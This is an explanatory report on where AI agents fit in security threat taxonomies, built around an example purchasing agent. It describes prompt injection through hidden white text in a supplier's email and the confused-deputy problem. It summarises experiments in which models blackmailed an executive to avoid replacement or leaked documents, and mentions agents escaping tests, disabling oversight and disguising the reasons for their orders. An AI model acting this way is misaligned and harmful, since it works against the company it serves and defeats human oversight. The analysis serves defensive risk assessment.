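# Threat taxonomies for AI agents inside organisations, and the boundary between threat source and asset

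## The four-part description of a threat, and what an AI agent inside an organisation is

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways an organisation's data, systems, money or staff can come to harm. Security teams use one to work out what to defend against and, after an incident, to record what happened. The taxonomies in common use were written with human attackers, human mistakes and failing machines in mind.

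An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail client or an ordering system. Inside an organisation, it may have its own account, read the company's correspondence and spend the company's money. It is not obvious where such an agent belongs in a classification that separates the source of harm from the thing harmed.

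A threat is usually described in four parts. A threat source exploits a vulnerability to perform an action against an asset. The source is whoever or whatever brings about the harmful event, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the source do harm, and the asset is anything of value that the organisation needs to protect. Some standards call the source a "threat agent" or "actor". The word "agent" in that older phrase refers to a role in the description, not to AI software. Whether an AI agent can fill that role is a large part of the problem.

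A case without AI shows how the four parts fit together. A payroll clerk updates employees' bank details when they change banks. The payroll software lets one person enter a new account number and release the month's payments without anyone else's approval. One month the clerk replaces the account numbers of twelve colleagues with that of an account she controls, runs the payroll, and collects twelve salaries. The clerk is the threat source, the missing approval step is the vulnerability, changing the numbers and releasing the payments is the action, and the salary money is the asset.

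The description is useful because each part points to a different remedy. The company can vet the people it puts in payroll, require a second signature, raise an alarm when several employees suddenly share a bank account, and arrange with the bank to hold unusual payments for a day. If the description left out the vulnerability, the theft would look like the fault of one dishonest clerk, and the same gap would remain for the next clerk to find.

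Two variations on the case help compare the standards. In the first, the clerk is honest but mistypes a digit, so one salary goes to a stranger. In the second, she types everything correctly, but a fault in the payroll software writes the wrong number into the file that goes to the bank. Money is misdirected in all three cases, but only the theft is intentional.

### How five schemes draw it

Common Criteria (2022), the international standard that laboratories use to evaluate the security of IT products such as operating systems and network devices, gives the shortest definition. A threat "consists of an adverse action performed by a threat agent on an asset". An adverse action influences a property from which the asset derives its value. The standard's examples of threat agents are hackers, users, computer processes and accidents, so the theft, the mistyped digit and the software fault all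 qualify. A threat description may include the threat agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, but these are optional. For example, one of the sample threats is a worm that slows down a wide-area network, and the description does not specify who released it.

Common Criteria defines a threat in three parts and treats vulnerability separately, as a weakness in the product under evaluation that someone could use to violate the product's security requirements. In the payroll case, the software's failure to enforce a second approval is a vulnerability only if its requirements include one. Without that requirement, the product has no vulnerability in this sense, even if the clerk can easily use it to rob the company.

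The same standard uses one word, "entity", for both ends of the action. A threat agent is an entity that could perform adverse actions, and an asset is an entity on which the owner presumably places value. Entities include users, information, sessions and resources, among other things. Nothing in the two definitions prevents one entity from being both. (These are the definitions of the 2022 text; a newer edition of the same part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026.)

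ISO/IEC 27005:2022 has a different purpose, which is to guide organisations in managing their information security risks. It offers two approaches to identifying them. In the event-based approach, assessors start with the sources of risk and what those sources want, then build broad scenarios of how a source might get it. In the asset-based approach, they start with an inventory of assets and ask, for each, which threats could exploit which vulnerabilities. At the payroll company, an assessor using the event-based approach would start by supposing that somebody in finance might want money, while one using the asset-based approach would start with the payroll file. Both should identify the clerk. The assessor using the asset-based approach is more likely to find the mistyped digit, because that approach covers everything that can happen to the file, whether or not anyone wants it to happen.

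The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in Special Publication 800-30, sorts the sources themselves. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which it wrote for federal agencies, has four types:

- Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on information technology. Insiders, people with authorised access who can do harm by using it, belong here when they act on purpose.
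- Accidental sources are individuals who make errors in the course of their everyday work.
- Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software.
- Environmental sources are natural disasters and failures of outside infrastructure, such as a flood or a power cut.

The thieving clerk is adversarial, the mistyped digit accidental, and the software fault structural, although the last fits a little awkwardly. NIST describes structural failures as the result of "aging, resource depletion, or other circumstances which exceed expected operating parameters", and a programming mistake present from the start is not a result of aging. The taxonomy of threat sources lists software only under the structural type. The glossary defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, and malware appears in the list of threat events as something an adversary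 delivers.

NIST separates the source of a threat from the event because very different sources can cause the same event. In NIST's example, a provisioning server (a machine that sets up accounts or other machines) can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. NIST asks assessors to rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, but for other types of source they rate only the range of effects.

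NIST defines a threat source as either an intent and method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation and method that may exploit one by accident. Taken literally, this makes the source a plan or a situation, though the taxonomy then lists people and things. NIST also defines vulnerability broadly, to include weaknesses in information systems, security procedures, internal controls or their implementation, as well as in governance and business processes. Under this definition, the missing approval step is a vulnerability whether or not anyone wrote a requirement for it.

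FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for estimating how often losses will occur and how much they will cost. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes its definitions in *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, currently version 3.0.1 (November 2021). *Risk Taxonomy* defines a threat agent as any agent that can act against an asset in a way that can cause harm, and gives an object, a substance and a human as examples. A tornado and a technician who trips over a power cord are therefore both threat agents.

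FAIR comes closer than the other schemes to covering AI. The analyst estimates the probability that a threat agent will act once it is in contact with an asset. The Open Group says this estimate matters only for "thinking" threat agents, which include humans, other animals and "artificially intelligent Threat Agents, such as malicious programs". A tornado, by contrast, always acts. The Open Group adds that malicious programs of this kind are extensions of their human creators. That is reasonable for a computer virus, but harder to apply to software whose makers and owners wanted it to do something useful. The 2021 text does not discuss that case.

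Two of FAIR's other terms depart from the usual description. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means the probability that an act against an asset ends in a loss, so the missing approval step counts as an absent control. Its assets are information, information systems and their components, so the asset in the payroll theft is the payroll record, and the amount stolen is the size of the loss.

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, gives analysts a common set of categories for incidents that have already happened. It also has four parts, but they are different ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* lists them as actor (whose actions affected the assets), action (what the actions were), asset (which assets they affected) and attribute (how they affected them). In the payroll theft, the attribute is the integrity of the records, since the clerk altered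 them. None of the four parts covers why the clerk was able to do it.

VERIS assumes that every incident has at least one entry on each of the four axes. The analyst may mark the actor as external, internal, partner or unknown, according to the actor's relationship to the organisation. Software appears on the action axis, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes as covering both what attackers do at the keyboard and what software automates. Intent matters for only some actions. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines hacking as intentional access or harm without authorisation or beyond it, and has separate categories for error and for misuse of legitimate access, which fits the clerk. VERIS keeps the permitted values in a separate file from the main schema, and its maintainers expect to update that file more often. Adding a new kind of actor would therefore be a small clerical change,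 though agreeing on what it meant would take longer.

| Scheme | Does a threat require intent? | Does it require a vulnerability? | Can software be the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | No; motivation is an optional attribute | Not in the definition of a threat; defined separately | Yes; computer processes are an example |
| ISO/IEC 27005:2022 | No | On the asset-based route | Yes, as a technical failure |
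| NIST | Only for adversarial sources | Yes; it is part of the definition of a threat source | Only as a structural failure |
| The Open Group's FAIR | No | Only in the sense of a probability | Yes, including "artificially intelligent" programs |
| VERIS | Only for some actions, such as hacking | No; none of the four axes records it | No stated place as an actor; appears under action |

The four-part description is thus a composite. NIST comes closest to it, with a source that initiates an event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an impact. The others omit a part or use its name for something else. Of the three columns, the one on intent is the most uniform, since none of the five schemes requires intent in every case. These texts therefore don't support excluding AI agents as threat sources on the ground that software has no intentions. The schemes disagree mainly about software.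 Common Criteria accepts a computer process as a threat agent without further comment, while NIST counts the same process as a source only if it has failed.

### The parts of an AI agent

A company uses an AI agent to buy routine supplies. The agent reads emails from suppliers, looks up vendors in the company's database, and issues purchase orders. It does this through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent is simple by current standards, but it has all the parts that matter for describing threats.

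An agent is built around a model, which takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. In most companies, the model is a rented service that an outside developer built and many other customers also use. The purchasing department cannot look inside it or change it.

The instructions are text the company writes to set out the AI agent's job and its limits, for instance that it should order only from vendors in the database and refer any order above 5,000 euros to a human buyer. The model processes them along with the rest of its input, and its output usually follows them, but the written limit does not itself block an order for 6,000 euros. If the company wants a hard limit, it has to build one into the ordering system.

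The model's context is everything it receives in a single call. For the purchasing AI agent, that means the instructions, the supplier's email, the results of any database queries so far, and the model's own earlier output on the task. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence. Labels can mark where each passage came from, but they are also part of the sequence.

Because the model retains nothing, anything that should last beyond one task must be stored outside it, in the memory, which is usually a file or a database. After an order, the AI agent might save a note that a supplier delivers only on Thursdays, and the surrounding software will add that note to the context the next time the supplier writes. A sentence from an email in March can therefore affect an order in June.

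The model only produces text, so it needs tools to send an order. A tool is a function that an ordinary program offers to the model, such as "look up vendor" or "issue order". To use one, the model outputs a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and the details. The program around the model, which developers often call the harness or scaffold, runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

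The last part is the credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that the program presents to other systems. When the vendor database or the ordering system receives a request from the service account, it checks what rights the administrators gave that account and allows or refuses the request. It does not interact with the model and has no information about the reasons for the request.

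For example, a supplier emails a quote for 400 air filters. The harness puts the email into the context after the instructions and calls the model. The model outputs a request to look up the supplier. The harness runs the query under the service account and adds the supplier's record, which includes the agreed price, to the context. On the next call, the model outputs a request to order 400 filters at that price. The ordering system confirms that the service account may issue orders of this size and sends the order. The company now owes the supplier money, although no employee took part in the order. The harness saves a note for next time.

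The company is the principal here, meaning the AI agent acts on its behalf and uses its authority. The supplier is not a principal, although the agent reads its words in the same context as the company's.

Like the AI agent, the payroll clerk has an account, a job description, software to work with and a memory of earlier months. But she is one person, so if she steals, the thief is easy to identify. The AI agent's parts come from several parties. An outside developer supplied the model, the purchasing department wrote the instructions, suppliers write much of the context, and the IT department issued the credentials. "The AI agent placed the order" is therefore true but doesn't identify which of these contributions led to the order.

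### Two questions about the purchasing AI agent

Suppose now that the order goes out for 4,000 filters at twice the agreed price. The action is issuing a purchase order, which the company deployed the AI agent to do. The asset seems to be the company's money. The source is harder to identify. It could be the supplier, if something in the email steered the model towards the larger figure. It could also be the employee who wrote loose instructions, or the AI agent itself, if neither the email nor the instructions explain the number. The vulnerability might be an ordering system with no upper limit, as in the payroll case, or something about how the model handles text, which requiring a second signature would not fix.

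The first question is whether each of the four parts can be usefully filled in for a system like this one. A company can always name "the AI agent" as the source, but that entry is useful only if it helps the company decide what to change, as "the clerk" and "no second approval" did.

The second question arises because the purchasing AI agent can fill more than one part of the description. The company paid for it and relies on it, and its service account would be valuable to a thief. An assessor on the asset-based route of ISO/IEC 27005 would therefore list it as something to protect. An assessor on the event-based route, asking what could send the company's money to the wrong place, might well put the same AI agent at the top of the list of sources. Staff have always been in a somewhat similar position, since a company protects them and also has to guard against misuse of their access. For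 AI agents, the question to settle is what happens to the description, and to the defences that follow from it, when one system fills two of its parts.

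## The threat source: attacker, insider or faulty software

The purchasing AI agent has ordered 4,000 air filters at twice the agreed price. The ordering system's log records the service account, the supplier, the quantity, the price and the time. The entry would look the same whatever had led to the order, so the company cannot identify the threat source from the log alone.

### One order, four origins

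An outsider may have caused it. Someone has broken into a supplier's mailbox and plans to redirect the payment later. He sends a quote from that mailbox with a line in white type stating that the company has approved a bulk purchase of 4,000 filters at the new price. The model receives the line in the same context as the company's instructions and follows it. This is prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows text planted in material it reads as if the text came from its principal. The outsider did this without an account at the company.

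Or an employee may have requested the overpriced order. For example, a buyer who is allowed to give the AI agent tasks might tell it to place the order after agreeing with a friend at the supplier to split the overpayment. The request is technically genuine because it comes from an account with the right to make it.

The order may also be one that nobody wanted. The supplier has changed the layout of its quotes, and the model takes the quantity from the wrong column and the price from the line for a better grade of filter. It might get both right if given the same quote the next day.

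Finally, the cause may be misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developer or deployer intended. The company wanted filters in stock at a sensible cost. Suppose training has produced a model that avoids shortages at any price and orders far more than anyone needs whenever stock runs low. This model read the quote correctly. It may also enter the reason for the order as "routine restocking", which rarely prompts questions.

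A single order gives little basis for telling a mistake from misalignment, but a large number of orders should make the difference clearer. Misreadings tend to be too high in some orders and too low in others, and they should stop when the supplier restores the quote's old layout. A misaligned AI agent would err in one direction whatever the layout. To test for this, the company can run the same email through the AI agent a hundred times, which it could never do with a clerk. The result may still be unclear, because a model that always misreads the same column also errs in one direction.

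The company needs to know the origin because each one needs a different fix. Dismissing the buyer won't secure the supplier's hacked mailbox. Clearer quotes from the supplier help with the misreading but won't correct a model that overbuys. The company may have to change models or raise that problem with the developer.

### How NIST and VERIS classify them

The people are easy to classify under NIST's four types of threat source. The outsider is an adversarial source, and so is the buyer, who is an insider acting deliberately.

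The misread quote is harder to classify. It resembles one of NIST's accidental errors, but no individual made it. That leaves the structural type, but nothing broke. The email was of ordinary length, the servers had spare capacity, and the model generated text from its input as it always does. The misreading was also within expected operating parameters, since a company that rents a language model should expect one occasionally.

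Misalignment also falls under the structural type, because NIST's adversaries are always people or their organisations. Assessors rate intent only for adversaries, so the classification misses an important difference between a worn-out disk and an AI agent that words its reasons to avoid questions.

VERIS is a vocabulary for recording incidents. Its *Threat Actors* page (2014) describes actors as entities that cause or contribute to an incident, intentionally or not, but the categories it lists are narrower. Internal actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. Partners are suppliers, vendors and other firms with a business relationship. External actors are everyone else, plus acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance. VERIS has therefore long included actors that are not people, but it classes them as external, a category that typically implies no trust or privilege.

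The outsider who injected the text is an external actor and the dishonest buyer is an internal one, both with a financial motive. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) has a specific value for each actor, such as "organized crime" or "unaffiliated" for the outsider and "finance" for the buyer.

Two rules narrow the list of actors. First, VERIS leaves out anyone whose only part was a contributory error, so the employee who wrote loose instructions for the AI agent would not appear in the record of the injection. Second, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that uses VERIS to classify thousands of breaches, counts a partner as the actor only if the partner initiated the incident. A partner that an attacker used as a route in is a vector. The rule does not mention AI agents, but the same reasoning would make the AI agent a vector when it carries out instructions in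 an outsider's text.

*Topic Specific Guidance*, part of the VERIS documentation, sets a precedent for honest mistakes by treating a lost laptop as an error by an internal actor. The motive list includes "NA" for unintentional actions. By analogy, the misread quote would be an error by an internal actor with the motive "NA". The actor's variety is harder to classify, because VERIS lists thirteen kinds of staff, from cashier to security guard, plus "Unknown" and "Other", and an AI agent fits only "Other".

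An analyst might look for a better fit in another category. The model's developer is a partner, but it did not initiate the order. "Random chance" is defensible, since models usually pick their words partly at random, but choosing it would mean recording a system with its own company account as an outside force.

The motive categories also fit misalignment poorly. "NA" would be wrong, because the order served a goal, though not one the company intended. The named motives are human ones: money, fear, fun, a grudge, ideology. "Convenience" might describe an AI agent that skips an approval step to finish sooner, but it doesn't describe overbuying, so the motive is again "Other".

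| Origin of the order | NIST source type | VERIS actor | VERIS motive | Where no value fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's injected text | Adversarial | External | Financial | The person has a value in both schemes |
| Dishonest buyer's request | Adversarial, as an insider | Internal, finance | Financial | The person has a value in both schemes |
| AI agent's own mistake | Structural, though nothing failed | Internal, "Other" | NA | NIST has no error without an individual; VERIS has no variety for the actor |
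| Misalignment | Structural | Internal, "Other" | "Other" | NIST has no rating for the goal; VERIS has neither a variety nor a motive |

The analyst's choice between "Other" and "Unknown" affects the statistics. Verizon counts "Other", which means the analyst knew the value but VERIS had no option for it. It treats "Unknown" as unmeasured and leaves it out of the sample. If analysts record half of the misaligned AI agents they encounter as "Unknown", the annual figures will omit that half.

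The 2014 lists, from version 1.3 of VERIS, contain no value for an AI agent. A later revision could have added one, so an analyst should check the values in the version in use. The notice in VERIS's code repository names version 1.3.2, but that is out of date, since the Center for Threat-Informed Defense had moved its own work to 1.3.7 by 2023. Verizon's 2026 report, which covers incidents up to October 2025, still describes internal actors as staff, and the two internal varieties it discusses are end-users (75%) and system administrators (19%). VERIS's maintainers have considered recording the order in which actors and actions came into an incident, which would help with injection, where the outsider comes before the AI agent.

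### The proposal to treat AI agents as insiders

Since an AI agent has an account, duties and access to things of value, one solution is to classify it as staff rather than software. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer proposed this in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The views are theirs, not the institute's. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Trusting someone means giving them access to things we value, and betraying that trust means exploiting the access, or intending to, for unauthorised purposes. They argue that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

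The definition fits some of the origins. An AI agent that overbuys and disguises the reason is using legitimate access for an unauthorised purpose. Martin and Mercer also count AI systems that criminals or hostile states have subverted, which would include the case of the injected text. The misread quote fits poorly because a misreading has no purpose. The commentary acknowledges that AI systems, like people, sometimes do harm unwittingly, but a definition based on betrayal does not easily cover such harm.

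According to the RUSI commentary, few real cases had come to light. The only one it cites is a robot that "kidnapped" twelve other robots.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) defines an insider without requiring betrayal. It is a policy memo for the US government, written mainly by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The memo starts from the National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, under which an insider uses "her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the security of the United States. It extracts two elements from this and similar definitions. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not.

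In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues illustrate AI models' access with the US Department of War, which now runs them on its classified networks. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and AI agents that personnel build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. They also count an insider's "special understanding" of how an organisation works as a less obvious kind of access. An AI model gains some of this understanding when it scans a network for weaknesses.

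The memo matches harmful actions that researchers have seen in tests to categories security officers already use. If a model secretly reported its employer to a newspaper and the report contained classified material, that would be a leak. Tampering with a task or system would be sabotage. A model that copied out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might be committing theft of government property. The categories also cover ordinary mistakes, since officers call an accidental disclosure a spill.

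The memo then claims that existing frameworks leave a gap in coverage. Most, "but not all", refer to "a person" or define insiders as personnel, so a programme that follows them may not cover AI models at all. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI models may therefore pose a higher risk than people do, because organisations already run programmes for human insiders. That follows only if AI models do damage about as often as people do, which the memo does not try to show. A private company can close the gap quickly by rewriting its insider policy, but Congress would take longer to amend an act that refers to "a person".

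The memo's two elements are too broad. The payroll program that writes a wrong account number into the bank file also has authorised access and causes unintended damage, so it too is an insider unless "takes actions" excludes ordinary software. The RUSI paper avoids this by restricting "AI" to systems with complex capabilities comparable to those of people, but that boundary is hard to draw.

The two elements also give the same answer in all four cases of the 4,000 filters. The AI agent is an insider each time, because it had authorised access and did harm with it, wittingly or not. The label is enough to decide which account to suspend that evening, but not whether to call the police, the supplier, the personnel department or the developer.

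### Experiments on misaligned AI agents

The case for a new kind of insider depends mostly on misalignment, because the other origins have close counterparts among human attackers and human mistakes. The best-known evidence is *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 publication from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers tested sixteen models from several developers, each acting as an AI agent with access to a fictional company's email.

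In the main scenario, the instructions gave the model a harmless business goal. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that did not share that goal. Nobody asked the model to do anything about either fact. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced but did not eliminate it.

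Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was artificial. The scenario put the affair and the replacement close together in a small set of emails and left the model few other ways to keep its goal. Anthropic also knew of no such case in real use. The rates are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 state whether it was in a test or a real situation, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Realistic settings may bring out more of the behaviour, but a model's statement about its situation is weak evidence of what produced its output.

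Tests of later models have had mixed results. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported far less of this behaviour than in earlier Claude models. It also reported that the model often said it seemed to be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the scenario. Pistillo and colleagues cite 2026 documents on sabotage from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR, and another 2026 paper on models that hack and self-replicate. They also list covert attempts to reach restricted tools and attempts to disable oversight.

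The memo describes these as preliminary forms of the behaviour and gives no rates. It cautions that conduct in controlled adversarial environments "does not necessarily entail" the same conduct after deployment. The tests establish that some models can act as a harmful insider would, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a purchasing AI agent will do so. The 2025 percentages are especially unsuitable for this because they come from models that their developers have since replaced.

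### How often companies report it

Surveys provide some evidence from inside companies, though it is imprecise. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees, published in October 2026 by Trellix, a security vendor. Of the respondents, 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past twelve months, and 78% said their definition of insiders includes AI agents and machine identities.

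The 95% figure is less striking than it looks because it counts any linked incident, however small, and 587 of the 600 companies had an insider incident of some kind. The AI agent need not have caused the incident, which could count if an employee pasted a customer list into the agent or an outsider steered it. A vendor that sells protection against such incidents also has an interest in a high figure.

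The survey's breakdown of incidents by cause is more useful. Across the 587 companies, employees and other trusted users caused an average of 72% of insider incidents, 43% through carelessness or accident and 29% through deliberate abuse. AI or autonomous systems caused the other 28%. The survey separates carelessness from malice for people but puts all AI incidents into one category, so the 28% combines injected text, mistakes and misalignment in unknown proportions.

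Some of that year's incidents were serious. Help Net Security mentions an AI agent that was researching public spending on medicines and, in June 2026, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, including non-public files. It also mentions the AI agents that broke out of a controlled test in July and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that AI agents can reach systems nobody meant them to reach, but the typical incident in the 28% may not resemble them.

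Over three-quarters of the security chiefs surveyed already count AI agents as insiders, but Verizon still describes the internal category as employees, contractors, interns and other staff. A company could therefore count an AI agent as an insider in its own policy but find no variety for it when submitting an incident.

### Is the risk "functionally indistinguishable"?

Pistillo and colleagues go further than saying that AI agents meet the definition of an insider. They call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This is right if "functionally" refers to the damage. The company owes the supplier the same sum whether a clerk or an AI agent placed the order, and the ordering system receives the same request. But the source entry is meant to help the company choose a defence, and the differences between people and AI agents matter for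 that choice.

The clearest difference between an AI agent and a human insider is that the agent can be copied. One clerk's dishonesty is little evidence about the clerk at the next desk. If the company runs ten purchasing AI agents on the same model, a tendency to overbuy in one is probably present in all ten, and in the AI agents of other customers who rent that model. Closing one agent's service account would therefore probably leave the problem in the others. A second signature also loses much of its value if the second signatory is another AI agent on the same model, which is likely to misread the same quote in the same way. Copying is also useful, because it lets the company rerun the order a hundred times.

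AI agents can act much faster than most human insiders. The security chiefs in the Trellix survey said they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In those 15 hours, a purchasing AI agent that issued one bad order a minute would send 900, whereas the payroll clerk had only one payday a month to exploit. A person with a script can also act quickly, but an AI agent can do so without any preparation.

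The comparison with people gives little guidance on motive. Much of what organisations know about human insiders concerns the circumstances that turn an employee against them. VERIS, for example, has a field for whether an internal actor was recently demoted, passed over for promotion, reprimanded or let go. An AI agent has no career, debts or family to investigate. The RUSI paper concedes that security practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs in people and says that it is harder still to know what to look for in AI. The Anthropic experiments offer one parallel, because the pressure on the model was its imminent replacement, which is roughly what VERIS calls "let go". It is unknown whether imminent replacement is a warning sign outside the invented company in those experiments.

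The clerk and the AI agent differ most in how they respond to deterrence. The clerk can weigh twelve salaries against dismissal and prison, but an AI agent has no wages or liberty to lose. Threatening in its instructions to shut it down adds more text to its context, which may change the output, but not reliably in the way the company wants. In Anthropic's main scenario, the prospect of replacement was part of the set-up in which models turned to blackmail. Deterrence still works on the people around the AI agent, since a buyer who considers using it for fraud can fear prosecution and the developer can fear losing customers.

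This suggests a narrower version of the memo's claim. Rules about access and damage can be the same for AI agents and employees, because they depend on what an account can do, but rules that rely on a person's history, fears or prospects don't transfer to agents.

### The case against a separate category

Some practitioners think the discussion makes too much of AI. In a column for SC Media (2026), Aviv Nahum, the chief executive of Above Security, writes that AI "isn't a new insider risk category". In his view, many insider-risk programmes never had a way to find out why someone was performing a task, and AI exposes this existing failing. He argues that a company whose programme can answer that question for its employees has already started on the problem of AI agents.

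Nahum relies on Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, who proposes that insider programmes mature in five stages, from rules about which documents may leave the organisation to judgements about risk across all of it. Nahum takes this to show that AI agents don't need a separate programme. He argues that the company has to ask what an identity does and whether that matters, whether the identity belongs to a person or an AI agent. Nahum has a commercial stake in this conclusion, as Trellix has in its survey, but his argument doesn't depend on that stake.

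By contrast, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing security measures and governance may no longer be enough when AI agents act against the systems they operate within. The paper draws on interviews with experts from industry, government and research, and on a workshop held to rank the most pressing work in AI security. Threat modelling of attacks by an advanced AI system on its own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth among the experts' ten most cost-effective projects. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for two firms that sell AI security services. RAND, the research institute that employs several of the others, put the paper through independent review.

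The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nahum calls AI agents "agentic insiders", so he accepts the label but objects to a separate category and programme. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to adapt its established insider measures to AI models, which is closer to extending an existing programme than to creating a new one. The RUSI paper also says that the basic principles of personnel security carry over to AI agents.

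Nahum has the better argument about the programme. A separate team for AI agents would handle the dishonest buyer badly, because that fraud involves both a person and an AI agent, and one team would see the buyer's request while the other saw the order. He is less convincing about putting AI agents in the insider category. His test is whether the programme can discover why a task was performed. For an employee, the reason is usually her own motive or mistake. For an AI agent, it may be a sentence written by an outsider, the buyer's greed, a misread column or a goal acquired in training, and the company would have to deal with a different party in each case. A single programme can handle all of these if it records whoever or whatever prompted the order separately from the AI agent that carried it out.

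## The vulnerability: text taken as instructions, and how the weakness is scored

The order for 4,000 filters may have come from a line of white type in a supplier's quote. If so, the threat source is clearly an outsider who had broken into the supplier's mailbox, but the vulnerability is harder to name. The payroll theft depended on a missing approval step, which the company could add. The white line would have worked because of how a language model handles text, and the purchasing department cannot alter the model it rents.

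### One stream for instructions and data

Older software has a similar weakness with a well-understood remedy. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name, and the program behind it pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database delete a table. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. They prevent it by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as part of the command.

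A language model has no such second channel, so any passage in its context can affect the output. Developers train models to give the company's instructions more weight than text in an email, but this only makes the right output more likely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists this training among current lines of research, along with detecting injection attempts and marking which passages are data. The NCSC sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

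The AI agent's job is to act on what suppliers write, so the company can't solve the problem by having the agent disregard it. A new price in a quote, for example, should change the order. Suppliers also make requests that the company is happy to meet, such as "please put reference 7731 on the purchase order". That request has the same grammatical form as "please order 4,000 filters". A supplier is entitled to decide which reference it wants on the order but not how much the company buys, and the wording of the requests doesn't show that difference. Software that screened emails for commands would block the harmless request. It would also miss the white line, which was worded as a statement that the company had approved a bulk purchase.

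### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote these to a file in a system directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write.

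The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write in that directory. The compiler could, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority and has induced it to do so. Hardy explains that the compiler in his example ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and its licence. It had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

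Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use those. Refusing the system directory would block people with legitimate access to it, and refusing the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. He also points out that the debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence.

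The purchasing AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler. Its service account corresponds to the licence, and the supplier's email to the file name. The ordering system checks whether the service account may place the order, just as the operating system checked the compiler's licence, but neither checks who prompted the request. Hardy's remark about the licence also applies here. If the AI agent only summarised suppliers' emails, the white line could at worst produce a misleading summary. Once the IT department adds the ordering tool, the same line can make the agent spend money, even though the model hasn't changed.

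The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A customer could misdirect the compiler only through the file name field, whereas any sentence in the AI agent's context can affect any of its tool requests. The NCSC still recommends thinking of prompt injection this way, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C, who wrote the guidance, says that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection rather than hope for a fix, and that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

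Tymshare first tried to fix the compiler by adding a system call that let it "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file would have nothing to supply, even if they knew the file's name.

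The purchasing department could use the same idea. When a quote arrives, the harness (the ordinary program around the model) could create a permit for one order of at most 500 filters from that supplier, at the price in the vendor database. An order for 4,000 at twice the price would then fail, whatever the email contained. The outsider could still get the company to buy 500 filters when it needed only 400.

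The harness would have to set these limits before the model receives the email. In Hardy's design, a programmer decides in advance which capability the compiler uses for which file. If an AI agent holds permits for twenty suppliers at once, the model's output determines which one is used, and the supplier's text influences that output.

### EchoLeak: an injection with a vulnerability number

Security teams track known weaknesses through CVE, a public catalogue that gives each one a number. In June 2025, a prompt injection weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails, documents and chats, received the number CVE-2025-32711. Aim Security, the security firm that discovered it, named it EchoLeak.

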